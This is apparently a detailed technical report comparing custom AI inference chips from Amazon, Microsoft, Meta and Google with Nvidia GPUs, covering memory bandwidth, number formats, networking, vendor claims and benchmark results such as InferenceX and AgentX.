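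Suppose a programmer sends Ergo 4,000 tokens of code and asks it to fix a bug. Trainium3 processes these tokens together and builds the KV cache. Each token needs about 110 billion operations, so four Trainium3 chips at peak speed would take about 44 milliseconds.

The system then passes the work, including the cache, to the SRAM chips over Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), AWS's network for linking servers. A 1.3 GB cache would take 6.5 milliseconds to transfer at 1.6 terabits a second, the maximum for AWS's newest network card. A 42.9 GB cache, for a much longer conversation, would take about 215 milliseconds. Software can hide part of this delay by sending the cache for the model's first layers while Trainium3 is still working on later ones.

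At 2,200 tokens a second, the SRAM chips write a 500-token answer in 0.23 seconds, compared with 1.25 seconds at 400 tokens a second. If the answer includes a command to run a test, a Graviton5 processor runs the test. The output is new input for the model, so it goes through prefill before Ergo writes its next answer.

Splitting the stages also prevents one user's long prompt from delaying another user's answer. But AWS has to guess how many chips of each kind it will need. If customers send long prompts and want short answers, the decode chips may be idle while requests queue for prefill. Trainium3 can do either job, so AWS can reassign it, but the SRAM chip is much less flexible.

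### From 400 to 2,200 tokens a second

Dotson reports that Ergo generates 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone, more than twice the usual speed of models with similar abilities, and peaks at 2,200 with Trainium3SR. Both figures come from AWS. Comparing the two systems' tokens per dollar would also require the number of users and chips involved.

With 4-bit weights, Ergo reads 27.5 GB of weights for each token when it serves one user. Reaching 2,200 tokens a second would take about 60 TB/s of bandwidth. In theory, 13 Trainium3 chips could supply that, but they would also need to exchange results in every layer, with only 0.45 milliseconds available for each token.

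The limit is more serious with many users. A large batch uses nearly all the experts, so the system has to read about 550 GB at every step. Doing this 2,200 times a second requires 1,210 TB/s, but the 144 chips in an UltraServer provide only 706 TB/s in total. One UltraServer therefore couldn't give every user in a large batch 2,200 tokens a second, even if the chips exchanged results instantly.

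SRAM removes this limit. LeMagIT describes the new chip's memory as 58 times faster, which would be about 284 TB/s if the comparison is with the HBM of one Trainium3. Ergo runs only 5.5 times faster, probably because communication and arithmetic take up most of the time once memory is this fast.

### How many SRAM chips a model needs

SRAM's disadvantage is its small capacity. According to Xie and colleagues, Amazon had not disclosed all the details of the new chip by December 4, and the chip's SRAM capacity isn't publicly known. The table shows how many chips would be needed to hold Ergo's 550 GB of weights at several possible SRAM capacities, including Trainium3's.

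| Memory holding the model | Capacity per chip | Chips for the weights | Chips for each 1.3 GB cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium3's HBM | 144 GB | 4 | 0.01 |
| SRAM, same as Trainium3 | 256 MB | About 2,100 | 5 |
| SRAM, hypothetical | 500 MB | 1,100 | 2.6 |
| SRAM, hypothetical | 1 GB | 550 | 1.3 |

Even with 1 GB of SRAM per chip, AWS would need well over a hundred times as many chips as with Trainium3 to hold one copy of the model. It would need fewer if it kept part of the model in other memory or stored it in fewer bits. Each SRAM chip may also be cheaper than a Trainium3 because it doesn't need expensive HBM. But AWS would have to install all the chips before it could serve the first user, so the system makes economic sense only if enough customers keep it busy or pay extra for speed.

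Ergo's design reduces the memory it needs for caches. Three in four of its attention layers cover only a window of recent tokens, so their caches stop growing once the window is full. In a long conversation, the total cache approaches a quarter of what it would be if every layer covered the whole text. AWS says it designed Ergo and Trainium3SR together. Models with larger caches may be harder to fit.

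Agents benefit most from this speed. An agent that writes 20 answers of 500 tokens in sequence would spend 25 seconds on decode at 400 tokens a second and 4.5 seconds at 2,200. If prefill and tools took another 30 seconds, the task would take about 35 seconds instead of 55. Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, argues that people should judge models by completed tasks. A fast, cheap model can try again after a mistake, so it may complete more tasks than a slower model that is more often right the first time.

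AWS offers the faster service, called Turbo mode, only as a limited preview. EconoTimes' *AWS Previews Trainium3SR System* (2026) reports that Amazon will announce the price later.

### Raised targets for Trainium4

AWS first gave performance targets for Trainium4 in December 2025 and raised some of them a year later. Converge Digest lists the original targets, and Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, gives the new ones. Both sets are relative to Trainium3. The last column shows Trainium3's specifications multiplied by the latest target for each.

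| | December 2025 target | December 2026 target | Implied figure per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | At least 6 times | 10 times | 25 PFLOPS |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 3 times | Not given | 7.6 PFLOPS |
| HBM bandwidth | 4 times | 5 times | 24.5 TB/s |

Trainium4 will also have 288 GB of HBM, twice as much as Trainium3, and AWS expects to start deploying it in the second half of 2027. The tenfold increase in 4-bit arithmetic looks especially large because Trainium3 gains no speed from going below 8 bits. For a model that needs 8-bit numbers, the original target is a threefold increase.

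AWS partly credits AI agents for the higher arithmetic target. 智东西 reports that the agents ran hundreds of experiments on reducing a circuit's power use. Formal checks rejected any design that would give wrong results, and simulations compared the speed and power of the rest. In less than a week, the agents made one important circuit 30% more energy-efficient, a job that used to take months. The target rose by 67%, from six times to ten times, so other changes must have contributed too.

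Trainium4 will also have a new way to store numbers. If the 16 values of a 4-bit format are evenly spaced, the format wastes some of them on rare, extreme weights, while most weights are near the middle. AWS calculates that such a format gets only 78% of the precision 4 bits could offer. Moving more of the values toward the middle raises this to 84%.

AWS's method, Computed Permutation Trellis Coding (CPTC), encodes up to 256 numbers as a group, so it can use patterns that formats for single numbers can't. It reaches 98% in AWS's tests, and hardware decodes the numbers with almost no delay. Customers could use it to improve a 4-bit model's quality or to store the model at 3 bits per weight with about the same quality as existing 4-bit formats. Going from 4 bits to 3 would cut the weight data the chip reads by a quarter.

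CPTC also shrank KV caches by a factor of 3.54 with hardly any loss of quality. If that is relative to 16-bit caches, each 1.3 GB cache in the first section's example would shrink to about 0.37 GB. A Trainium4 could then serve 100 users of the example model at about 400 tokens a second each, compared with about 160 without compression. The compression results are also AWS's own and will depend on the model.

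Trainium4 will expand the scale-up domain from 144 chips to as many as 1,152, with twice the bandwidth between chips. Amazon is designing it to support NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's technology for linking chips, so that the same rack design can work for both Trainium and Nvidia GPUs.

### Anthropic and other users

Anthropic is the best-known user of Trainium. Chen and Patel report that it uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve its Claude models and to generate answers for reinforcement learning. According to Constellation Research, AWS had deployed more than a million Trainium chips of all generations by December 2025. Project Rainier, the computing cluster AWS built for Anthropic, was to have about a million Trainium2s, so Anthropic probably accounted for a large share of demand.

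This makes the chips' success harder to interpret. Anthropic has engineers who can write their own kernels, and few other customers do. Anthropic also buys and rents Google's TPUs in very large numbers, so Amazon can't count on future orders from it.

Smaller users of Trainium include the Japanese company Ricoh and the biotechnology company Metagenomi. AWS says that they and several others, including Anthropic, have cut training and inference costs by up to 50%, according to Converge Digest. The video company Decart uses Trainium to generate real-time video four times as fast as on GPUs, at half the cost.

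Many more customers use Trainium without knowing it. On Bedrock, they choose a model and AWS chooses the chip, so they don't have to use Neuron. AWS can tune a popular model once and serve it to everyone, so Trainium can handle a lot of inference even though its software is less mature than Nvidia's, and AWS can keep GPUs for customers who want them. It plans to deploy two million more over the next two years.

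### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy said on the third-quarter earnings call that the company would start selling Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027. Until now, customers have generally rented the chips through AWS. To prepare for the change, Amazon moved Annapurna Labs, its chip design group, into a separate organization in December 2025 under Peter DeSantis, who reports to Jassy. Xie and colleagues write that Annapurna now has its own profit-and-loss accounts.

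Supporters of Trainium think Amazon can undercut established chipmakers, which charge large markups. They cite tests in which Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300. Amazon already makes chips on a large scale. It puts the annual revenue run rate of its custom chip business, which includes other chips besides Trainium, at more than $25 billion.

AWS also offers AI Factories, an arrangement between renting and selling. The customer provides a building and electricity, and AWS installs and manages the equipment, which can include Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs or both. A company that buys Trainium3 outright will have to do more of the installation and management itself and run its models on Neuron without Bedrock. The quality of AWS's PyTorch support will therefore matter more to these buyers than to most AWS cloud customers.

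## Microsoft's Maia 200

Microsoft was the last of the four hyperscalers to present its own AI chip, the Maia 100, which came out in November 2023, six months after Meta's first MTIA. Microsoft planned to start installing it in early 2024, initially for services such as its Copilot assistant and Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published how many chips it installed or how much of its AI workload they handled. In 2023, SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia's GPUs to make up most of Microsoft's AI infrastructure in the medium term.

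In June 2025, Reuters cited a report by The Information that Microsoft had postponed mass production of its next chip, the Maia 200, from 2025 to 2026, partly because of design changes and staff turnover. Microsoft announced the chip on January 26, 2026. According to Microsoft's *Maia 200*, AI models were running on the chip within days of the first packaged part's arrival, and the first rack was in a data center in less than half the time that comparable projects take.

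Microsoft calls the Maia 200 its first system designed specifically for inference. The chip has 140 billion transistors, and TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometer process. It has 216 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 7 TB/s, nearly four times the Maia 100's 1.8 TB/s. It is rated at 750 watts. The older chip could use up to 700 watts, but *Maia 100*, a page of technical notes, lists the chip's power in use as 500 watts.

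### Tiles, clusters and two levels of SRAM

The smallest working unit of the Maia 200 is a tile. Each tile has a tensor unit for multiplying matrices, a vector processor for other calculations and a small control processor that schedules their work. Each tile also has its own SRAM and a DMA engine that moves data in and out. Several tiles form a cluster, which has a larger SRAM shared by all its tiles. The two levels of SRAM total 272 MB across the chip.

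That is about 1% of the space that the first section's example model needs for its weights, so the SRAM mostly holds data that the chip is about to use or has just produced. Dighe and Levin (2026), two Microsoft engineering executives, give examples in *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*. During attention, a tile can keep the partial scores and part of the keys and values in its own SRAM. When several clusters need the same weights, the chip reads them from HBM once and sends a copy to each cluster.

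On the Maia 200, the programmer or compiler chooses where to put this data and can pin it in place, whereas an ordinary processor cache automatically keeps the data likely to be needed again. The data-movement engines, tensor units and vector processors each work through their own queue of instructions and coordinate through semaphores, which signal when another unit has finished. The timing is therefore largely predictable before the program runs. The drawback, as with Meta's and Amazon's chips, is that kernels need tuning for the hardware to run fast.

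Microsoft presented its own test results at the Hot Chips conference in August. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication came very close to the chip's theoretical limit. Attention peaked at 1.65 PFLOPS, about a third of the chip's 8-bit peak. Softmax slows attention, as it does on other chips, so Microsoft overlaps softmax with the matrix multiplications.

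The Maia 200 has a lot of computing power for decode relative to its memory bandwidth. By the formula from the first section, its crossover is about 360 users, compared with 294 for Google's TPU 8i. With 100 users who each have a 1.3 GB cache, memory would limit the example model to about 45 tokens a second per user.

### Why FP4 and FP8

The Maia 100 used Microsoft's own MX6 and MX9 number formats. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* reports that Microsoft replaced them in the Maia 200 with standard FP4 and FP8 for compatibility with the wider industry, giving up any advantage its own formats had.

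Meta instead chose MX formats and others it designed itself, probably because it can convert its own models to a new format and check the results. Microsoft also serves models from OpenAI and open-source developers, and it wants to move them between Maia chips and GPUs. An unusual format would add a conversion and another accuracy check for every model.

The chip performs 10.1 PFLOPS at 4 bits, half that at 8 bits, and about 1.27 PFLOPS in the 16-bit format BF16. It can also multiply 4-bit weights by intermediate results kept at 8 bits for accuracy. Dedicated circuits convert between formats as fast as the data arrives, so a model can store its numbers in a small format and calculate in a larger one without slowing down.

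### Ethernet from the tray to the data center

Each tray holds four Maia 200s, and direct links connect every chip to the other three. Switches connect the trays in a rack, and a second level of switches connects up to 128 racks, or 6,144 chips. All these links use Ethernet, as they did on the Maia 100.

Dighe and Levin's main reason for using Ethernet is cost. Many companies make Ethernet switches, so Microsoft can choose among suppliers instead of depending on one company's proprietary links. The network controller is built into the chip, so Microsoft doesn't have to buy and power a separate card. The same network also handles both scale-up and scale-out, which usually have separate networks.

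Only the switches are really standard, because Microsoft designed both the network controller and the AI Transport Layer, the protocol that runs on top of Ethernet. The protocol spreads a message's packets over many paths and routes them around congestion, and the hardware can recover from some network faults.

The direct links carry the heaviest traffic without the delay of a switch, such as the partial results that four chips exchange when they split every layer of a model. Lighter traffic goes through the switches. Splitting the example model across four chips this way raises the maximum speed for a single user from 280 tokens a second to 1,120.

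Microsoft calls all 6,144 chips one scale-up domain because they all use the same protocol. That makes the figure hard to compare with the 72 chips in Meta's domain or the 144 in Amazon's. Two Maia chips in different racks can exchange data over a single network, but they are much less closely linked than two in the same tray.

Dighe and Levin argue that inference doesn't need a more expensive network, because it puts less pressure on the links between chips than training does. This argument is harder to make for mixture-of-experts models, whose experts are spread over many chips. In Microsoft's tests, AllReduce reached almost 1.3 TB/s, close to the 1.4 TB/s that each chip can send. AllToAll, which these models rely on, peaked at 655 GB/s.

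### Thirty percent better than what?

Microsoft's most important claim about the Maia 200 is that it delivers 30% better performance per dollar "than the latest generation hardware in our fleet today", meaning the newest equipment Microsoft was running in January 2026. Some reports wrongly said the comparison was with the Maia 100. It doesn't cover rival clouds either, although the full headline of ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator* suggests that the chip beats Amazon and Google on that measure. TechInformed interprets the claim correctly and adds that Microsoft isn't promising to replace every GPU.

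Microsoft hasn't named the hardware it compared with Maia 200, though it was probably an Nvidia GPU system. It also hasn't disclosed the model, the number format or the speed per user. If the claim holds for a given service, each token costs 23% less. Outsiders can't check the saving because it depends on what Microsoft pays for GPUs and its own chips, and the comparison will become less relevant as newer GPUs arrive.

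Microsoft's claims about rival chips are easier to check because they concern peak arithmetic speed. Microsoft says the Maia 200 has three times the FP4 performance of Trainium3. Amazon's documentation lists Trainium3 at about 2.5 PFLOPS at 4 bits, which would make the Maia 200 four times as fast, so Microsoft may be understating the difference. But the 4-bit comparison favors Microsoft most, because Trainium3 runs no faster at 4 bits than at 8. At 8 bits, the Maia 200 is twice as fast. Its memory bandwidth, which is a better guide to decode speed when both chips use the same format, is only about 40% higher.

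Microsoft switches to FP8 to compare the Maia 200 with Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, because Ironwood has no native 4-bit arithmetic. The Maia 200's peak is 5.07 PFLOPS, about 10% above Ironwood's 4.6. Differences in software and networking could easily erase a lead that small in practice.

Microsoft also called the Maia 200 the most powerful chip designed by any hyperscaler. Within three months, Meta had announced the MTIA 400, with 12 PFLOPS at 4-bit precision, and Google had announced the TPU 8i, which matches the Maia 200's arithmetic speed and has more memory bandwidth. The Maia 200 reached data centers before either chip.

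In October, Microsoft also claimed that the Maia 200 produces up to 1.7 times as much output per watt as leading GPU-based systems on AI features in Teams and Copilot, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026). These are real workloads, so the claim is more informative than a peak specification. But Microsoft chose these services and could tune them for its own chip, and it didn't name the GPUs.

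### Where the Maia 200 runs

Microsoft installed the first Maia 200s in a data center region near Des Moines, Iowa, and a region near Phoenix, Arizona, was next. By October 2026, it had also installed the chip in Europe and Australia. It hasn't said how many it has.

The chip runs models from OpenAI, Microsoft's own MAI models and open-source models. Microsoft said in January that the chip would run OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It also planned to use the chip to generate synthetic training data and answers for reinforcement learning, both for developing its own models. These jobs are mostly inference, so they suit a chip that is much slower at 16 bits than at lower precision.

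Microsoft 365 Copilot was already using the Maia 200 in October. Chiappetta (2026), in *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster*, describes the Copilot workloads as "limited". The coding assistant GitHub Copilot and Foundry, which businesses use to build on AI models, were due to follow by the end of the year. Microsoft had named Foundry in January as one of the services that would benefit from the chip, so that part of the rollout has taken most of a year.

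Outside developers can work with the chip's software more easily than with the chip itself. In January, Microsoft invited developers, AI startups and academics to apply for a preview of the Maia software development kit. They can write models in PyTorch and kernels in Triton, or use Microsoft's lower-level language, NPL (Nested Parallel Language), to control where data goes in SRAM. The kit includes a simulator and a cost calculator for estimating a model's performance without a chip.

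Peddie (2026) notes in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* that Microsoft has named no outside customers for its chips. Most people who use Maia chips do so indirectly, through Copilot. Amazon and Google give outside customers direct access to their chips.

The Maia 200 uses the same racks, power supplies and management software as Azure's GPU systems, so Microsoft can put either in the same data center. Microsoft presents the chip as one part of a mixed fleet. The sponsored paper *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* (Shrout, 2026) also describes it this way.

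### The Maia 300

On October 12, 2026, Microsoft announced a successor, the Maia 300, that gives memory a much higher priority. It has four compute chiplets, made by TSMC on a 2-nanometer process, and eight stacks of HBM4. Deutscher (2026), in *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*, notes that the chip has as much HBM as Nvidia's Rubin GPU but about 20% less bandwidth.

The last two rows of the table use the example model with caches of 1.3 GB, and the speeds are for 100 users.

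| | Maia 200 | Maia 300 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s |
| Chips per rack | 48 | 96 |
| Largest group of linked chips | 6,144 | 12,288 |
| Room for caches on one chip | 147 users | 202 users |
| Example model, tokens/s per user | 45 | 116 |

Bandwidth rises 2.6-fold, while Peddie puts the increase in computing power at up to 36%. If that figure is per chip, the crossover falls from about 360 users to about 190. Meta also raised bandwidth more than computing power between the MTIA 400 and the MTIA 450. Microsoft has also added instructions for softmax, another bottleneck Meta addressed in the MTIA 450.

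The Maia 300 changes number formats again, supporting an enhanced version of the 4-bit format MXFP4, and can store numbers in fewer than 3 bits. This is only partly a return to the Maia 100's approach, because that chip's MX6 and MX9 formats were Microsoft's own, while other companies' chips, including Trainium3, also support MXFP4.

Microsoft can choose how many chips to assign to prefill and how many to decode, and the KV cache moves between the two groups over the same Ethernet network. A service for long documents would get more prefill chips, and a chat service more decode chips. Unlike the chips in Amazon's Trainium3SR, every Maia 300 can do either job, so Microsoft can change the split when demand changes.

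Microsoft says a full rack will produce up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack. It will have twice as many chips, so each chip would produce up to 3.5 times as many tokens. That is more than the increase in bandwidth, so the claim also depends on smaller number formats, better software or other improvements.

Microsoft's efficiency claims are hard to reconcile. It expects the Maia 300 to produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than leading GPU-based systems, and more than 2.5 times as many per watt as the Maia 200. But if the Maia 200 is 1.7 times as efficient as leading GPUs, the Maia 300 should be more than four times as efficient as those GPUs. The two comparisons must use different GPUs or different workloads. The gap would disappear if the newer comparison used GPUs about three times as efficient, or if the 1.7 figure applied only to a few favorable services. InfoQ's *Microsoft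 Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners have questioned the newer claim. Tokens per megawatt also depend heavily on batch size.

Microsoft plans to make Maia the primary inference system for its own products, with "multi-gigawatt" deployments starting in 2027. Chief executive Satya Nadella calls this the company's "biggest bet yet on our own silicon" (Times of Oman, *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027*, 2026).

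How fast this will happen is uncertain. Abdullahi (2026), in *Microsoft Plans Maia 300 AI Chip Push Against Nvidia*, reported in August that Microsoft was seeking TSMC capacity for more than 300,000 chips in 2027. Two months later, a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026), said the plan could exceed a million chips that year. A rack of 96 chips uses about 167 kilowatts, or 1.74 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 300,000 chips would use about half a gigawatt and a million would use about 1.7 gigawatts, so a multi-gigawatt deployment will probably continue into 2028 unless Microsoft gets well over a million chips in 2027.

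## How the chips compare on paper and in tests

Microsoft compares the Maia 200 with Amazon's and Google's chips, Google compares the TPU 8i with an older TPU, and Meta compares the MTIA 450 with "leading commercial products" that it doesn't name. The table lists these chips alongside two Nvidia systems, each a rack of 72 GPUs. The GB300 NVL72 uses Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, uses Rubin GPUs.

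All figures are for a single chip. The MTIA figures are from Tom's Hardware's *Meta's new MTIA lineup joins hyperscalers' unified push for dedicated inferencing chips*. The GB300's usable memory and 4-bit speed are from SemiAnalysis, and the other Nvidia figures are from Nvidia's specifications. The 8-bit figures for Google's chips are estimates based on the assumption that the chips run half as fast at 8 bits as at 4 bits. A dash means there is no firm figure.

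| | Available | HBM (GB) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 8-bit PFLOPS | 4-bit PFLOPS | Power (W) | Scale-up domain (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 400 | Manufacture due from September 2026 | 288 | 9.2 | 6 | 12 | 1,200 | 72 |
| MTIA 450 | First half of 2027 | 288 | 18.4 | 7 | 21 | 1,400 | 72 |
| MTIA 500 | End of 2027 | 384–512 | 27.6 | 10 | 30 | 1,700 | 72, perhaps more |
| TPU 8i | Due by end of 2026 | 288 | 8.6 | About 5 | 10.1 | – | 1,152 |
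| TPU 8i Max | 2027 | 576 | 17.2 | About 10 | 20.2 | – | – |
| Trainium3 | December 2025 | 144 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 | – | 144 |
| Maia 200 | January 2026 | 216 | 7 | 5.1 | 10.1 | 750 | 6,144 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 278 | 8 | 5 | 15 | 1,400 | 72 |
| Vera Rubin | 2026 | 288 | 22 | About 17 | 35 | – | 72 |

Nvidia's chips have the most arithmetic relative to their memory bandwidth. The GB300 performs 1.9 PFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic for each TB/s of bandwidth, compared with 1.1 for the MTIA 450, 1.2 for the TPU 8i and 0.5 for Trainium3. This fits Meta's argument that GPU makers design for training, which needs more arithmetic than decode does.

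The Maia 200 has 9.3 GB/s of memory bandwidth per watt, compared with 7.7 for the MTIA 400 and 5.7 for the GB300. The MTIA 450 should reach 13.1. Power ratings don't always cover the same components, so small differences mean little.

### How specifications mislead

The MTIA 400 is 20% faster than the GB300 at 8 bits, but the GB300 is 25% faster at 4 bits. xpu.pub (2026) reports that the MTIA 400's peak throughput exceeds Blackwell's, which at 4 bits is true for the B200, an earlier Blackwell GPU (9 PFLOPS), but not for the newer B300 (13.5 PFLOPS) or the GB300 (15 PFLOPS).

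Nvidia also rates its chips for both "dense" and "sparse" arithmetic in some formats. In sparse arithmetic, the chip can skip zeros if two of every four neighboring weights are zero, which can double its rated speed. Few models in service have weights arranged this way, so the table uses the lower dense figures. For Rubin, Nvidia quotes 50 PFLOPS for 4-bit inference and 35 for 4-bit training. The table gives 35 because the higher figure relies on a compression feature whose benefit depends on the data.

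Link speeds are easy to misread because some companies count traffic in one direction and others add both directions together. According to Wccftech's *Meta ‘Sprays Out’ Four MTIA AI Chips in Two Years*, the MTIA 400, 450 and 500 each send 1.2 TB/s within their scale-up domain. Wccftech also reports that Nvidia advertises 130 TB/s for 72 GB300s, or 1.8 TB/s per chip. Nvidia's figure counts both directions, so each GPU sends 0.9 TB/s, and the MTIA chips' links are a third faster. The Maia 200 sends 1.4 TB/s.

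The speed of the links between Meta's chips stays the same from the MTIA 400 to the MTIA 500, while memory bandwidth triples. As memory reads get faster, the chips will spend a larger share of the time for each token exchanging data, especially with mixture-of-experts models.

Comparing single chips can also hide differences between whole systems. A GB300 has 63% more memory bandwidth than a Trainium3, but Amazon links twice as many chips in a full Trainium3 UltraServer as there are in a GB300 rack. The UltraServer therefore has more total bandwidth, at 706 TB/s compared with 576 TB/s. The two systems have about the same amount of memory.

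Release dates matter most for Meta because the MTIA 500 exists only as a design and a set of targets, while Amazon's customers have used Trainium3 for a year. By the time the MTIA 500 reaches data centers, it should be competing with Microsoft's Maia 300 and possibly Amazon's Trainium4.

### Meta's bandwidth claim

In March 2026, Meta described the MTIA 450's memory bandwidth as "much higher than that of existing leading commercial products". That was accurate at the time. The MTIA 450 has 18.4 TB/s, 2.3 times the 8 TB/s of the GB300 and AMD's MI355X.

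But Meta was comparing the MTIA 450, due in 2027, with chips already on sale. Vera Rubin, which has about 20% more bandwidth than the MTIA 450, was in full production by June 2026, according to Nvidia. Google's TPU 8i Max (17.2 TB/s) and Microsoft's Maia 300 (18 TB/s) will also be close by the time the MTIA 450 arrives. Its bandwidth will be competitive, but it won't have the large lead Meta's wording suggests.

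If the first section's example model served 100 users, each with a 1.3 GB cache, memory would limit a GB300 to about 52 tokens a second per user, an MTIA 450 to 119 and a Rubin GPU to 142. The MTIA 500 would reach 178, so Meta could take the lead at the end of 2027 if Nvidia has nothing faster on sale by then.

Even without the lead, the MTIA 450 could produce cheaper tokens if it costs much less than a Rubin GPU.

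### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

On November 9, 2026, the research group Epoch AI published an index that estimates how much inference a chip can do based on its arithmetic, its memory and the communication between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index uses a fixed workload and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents, so a chip with a score of 0.5 would do half as much of that work as a GB300.

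The results can differ greatly from a ranking by FLOPS. Nexithon Technologies reports that the GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of Nvidia's older H100 on the index's agent workloads, but only 2.5 times its 8-bit arithmetic speed. Each GB300 in a rack of 72 also has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a server of eight, although both use the same Blackwell Ultra silicon.

A simplified calculation, not Epoch's own, shows how gaps this large can arise. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 550 GB of weights, as Amazon's Ergo would at 4 bits, and each user has a 1.3 GB cache. With a large batch, each chip has to read 69 GB of weights at every step if the model is split across eight chips, but less than 8 GB if it is split across 72, which leaves more of each chip's bandwidth for users' caches.

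The table shows how many users each chip could serve at 60 tokens a second per user. The figures don't account for arithmetic or communication, which Epoch's index includes.

| Chip | Chips sharing the model | Weights read per chip, per step | Users per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8 | 69 GB | 0 |
| B300 | 8 | 69 GB | 50 |
| Trainium3 | 144 | 4 GB | 60 |
| GB300 | 72 | 8 GB | 97 |
| MTIA 400 | 72 | 8 GB | 112 |
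| MTIA 450 | 72 | 8 GB | 216 |
| Vera Rubin | 72 | 8 GB | 216 |

The H100 can't serve anyone at this speed because it can't read its share of the weights in time. At 45 tokens a second, it could serve four users, while a GB300 could serve 131, about 30 times as many. The MTIA 450 and Vera Rubin tie because both run out of memory capacity before bandwidth. At 150 tokens a second, where bandwidth is again the limit, Vera Rubin would serve about 20% more users than the MTIA 450.

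Epoch has also applied the index to chip sales. Li (2026) finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agent workloads grew much faster than 8-bit computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips evidently improved in memory and communication as well as arithmetic.

The index is still a model of performance, and its results depend on the workload Epoch chose. Nexithon's account gives scores only for Nvidia chips, so they can't be used to rank MTIA, Maia, Trainium and the TPUs.

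### Ironwood against Blackwell

The most detailed public measurements of custom chips come from InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs. The firm serves an open model on each system, using standard programs such as vLLM, and varies the settings and the number of simultaneous requests. It plots each run by speed per user and output, and a curve through the best points shows how much output an operator gives up to serve each user faster. SemiAnalysis calculates performance per dollar from its own estimates of the total cost of ownership.

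SemiAnalysis published the first outside results for Google's Ironwood on September 7, 2026, in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. The tests ran Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, using 8-bit numbers on both Ironwood and Nvidia's B200 and B300. Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than the Nvidia chips and led over much of the tested range.

Ironwood's lead came from its lower cost. Tom's Hardware lists it with 192 GB of HBM and 7.37 TB/s of bandwidth, which is slightly less bandwidth than either Nvidia chip has. SemiAnalysis' estimates imply that an Ironwood chip costs a large outside buyer about $1.21 an hour, while a more recent SemiAnalysis estimate for the B300 is $2.26. At those prices, a 50% lead in work per dollar means each Ironwood chip did only about 80% as much work as a B300.

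The test also left out some of Nvidia's strengths. Nvidia's chips can do 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood can't. Both systems generated one token at a time, without speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens with little compute and the full model checks them together. They also ran prefill and decode on the same chips. Google still had work to do on its TPU software for speculative decoding and for separating the two stages.

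SemiAnalysis compared the GB300 NVL72 separately because that system did split prefill from decode. Nvidia seems to have led in that comparison. In November, Shan and colleagues wrote that a split setup "restores parity" between Ironwood at 8 bits and the GB300 at 4 bits, which implies that Ironwood had been behind.

### From fixed prompts to coding agents

The September test used single requests. An AI agent makes many requests in a row, and each one includes most of the conversation so far. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a version of InferenceX in August that replays recorded agent sessions. SemiAnalysis spent more than $3 million on the dataset and runs the full set of tests on over 1,000 chips.

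The first dataset came from 393 sessions that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had shared. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. In about 44% of the sessions, the agent started other agents to do part of the work.

More than 95% of the input is usually already in the KV cache, so a chip doesn't need to process all 142,000 tokens again for each request. At 95%, prefill has to cover only about 7,100 new tokens. But the system must store the cache between requests and send the next request to a machine that can reach it. As SemiAnalysis points out, AgentX therefore tests cache capacity, request routing and data transfers as well as the chip. Fixed prompts are still the better test of the chip alone.

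A chip's total output also depends heavily on how fast it serves each user. With GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, each GB300 processed 17,187 tokens a second when each user received 130 tokens a second, and 9,535 when each user received 177.

### Ironwood on AgentX and Nvidia's response

On November 5, Shan and colleagues published AgentX results for Ironwood on four models.

| Model | Ironwood's number format | Ironwood's result per dollar |
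|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 8-bit | Ahead of GB300 at 8 bits at every speed, level with it at 4 bits |
| GLM-5.2 | 8-bit | 1.2 to 2.7 times B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X at 8 bits |
| Kimi K3 | 4-bit weights | Competitive with GB300, 1.15 to 2.5 times GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X |
| Muse Spark Open | 4-bit weights | Competitive |

The range for GLM-5.2 covers speeds of 60 to 300 tokens a second per user. Nvidia's chips still did better on this model when they ran at 4 bits, though Shan and colleagues note that this reduces accuracy somewhat. Nvidia's chips were the cheaper choice for a service that can accept the lower quality.

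After Ironwood at 8 bits beat the GB300 at 4 bits in the first Qwen result, Nvidia put engineers and large groups of AI agents to work on its software late into the night and on weekends, according to Shan and colleagues. Against Nvidia's first new submission, Ironwood still delivered 1.64 times as much performance per dollar across most of the curve, at the price an outside customer would pay.

The same article describes the two systems as level, so the gap must depend on which configurations it compares. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia could regain a slight lead by using 4-bit numbers while Ironwood uses 8-bit ones, but doubts that Nvidia can lead on every model when both use 8 bits. The exchange shows that a published lead can be out of date within weeks, even when neither company has changed its hardware.

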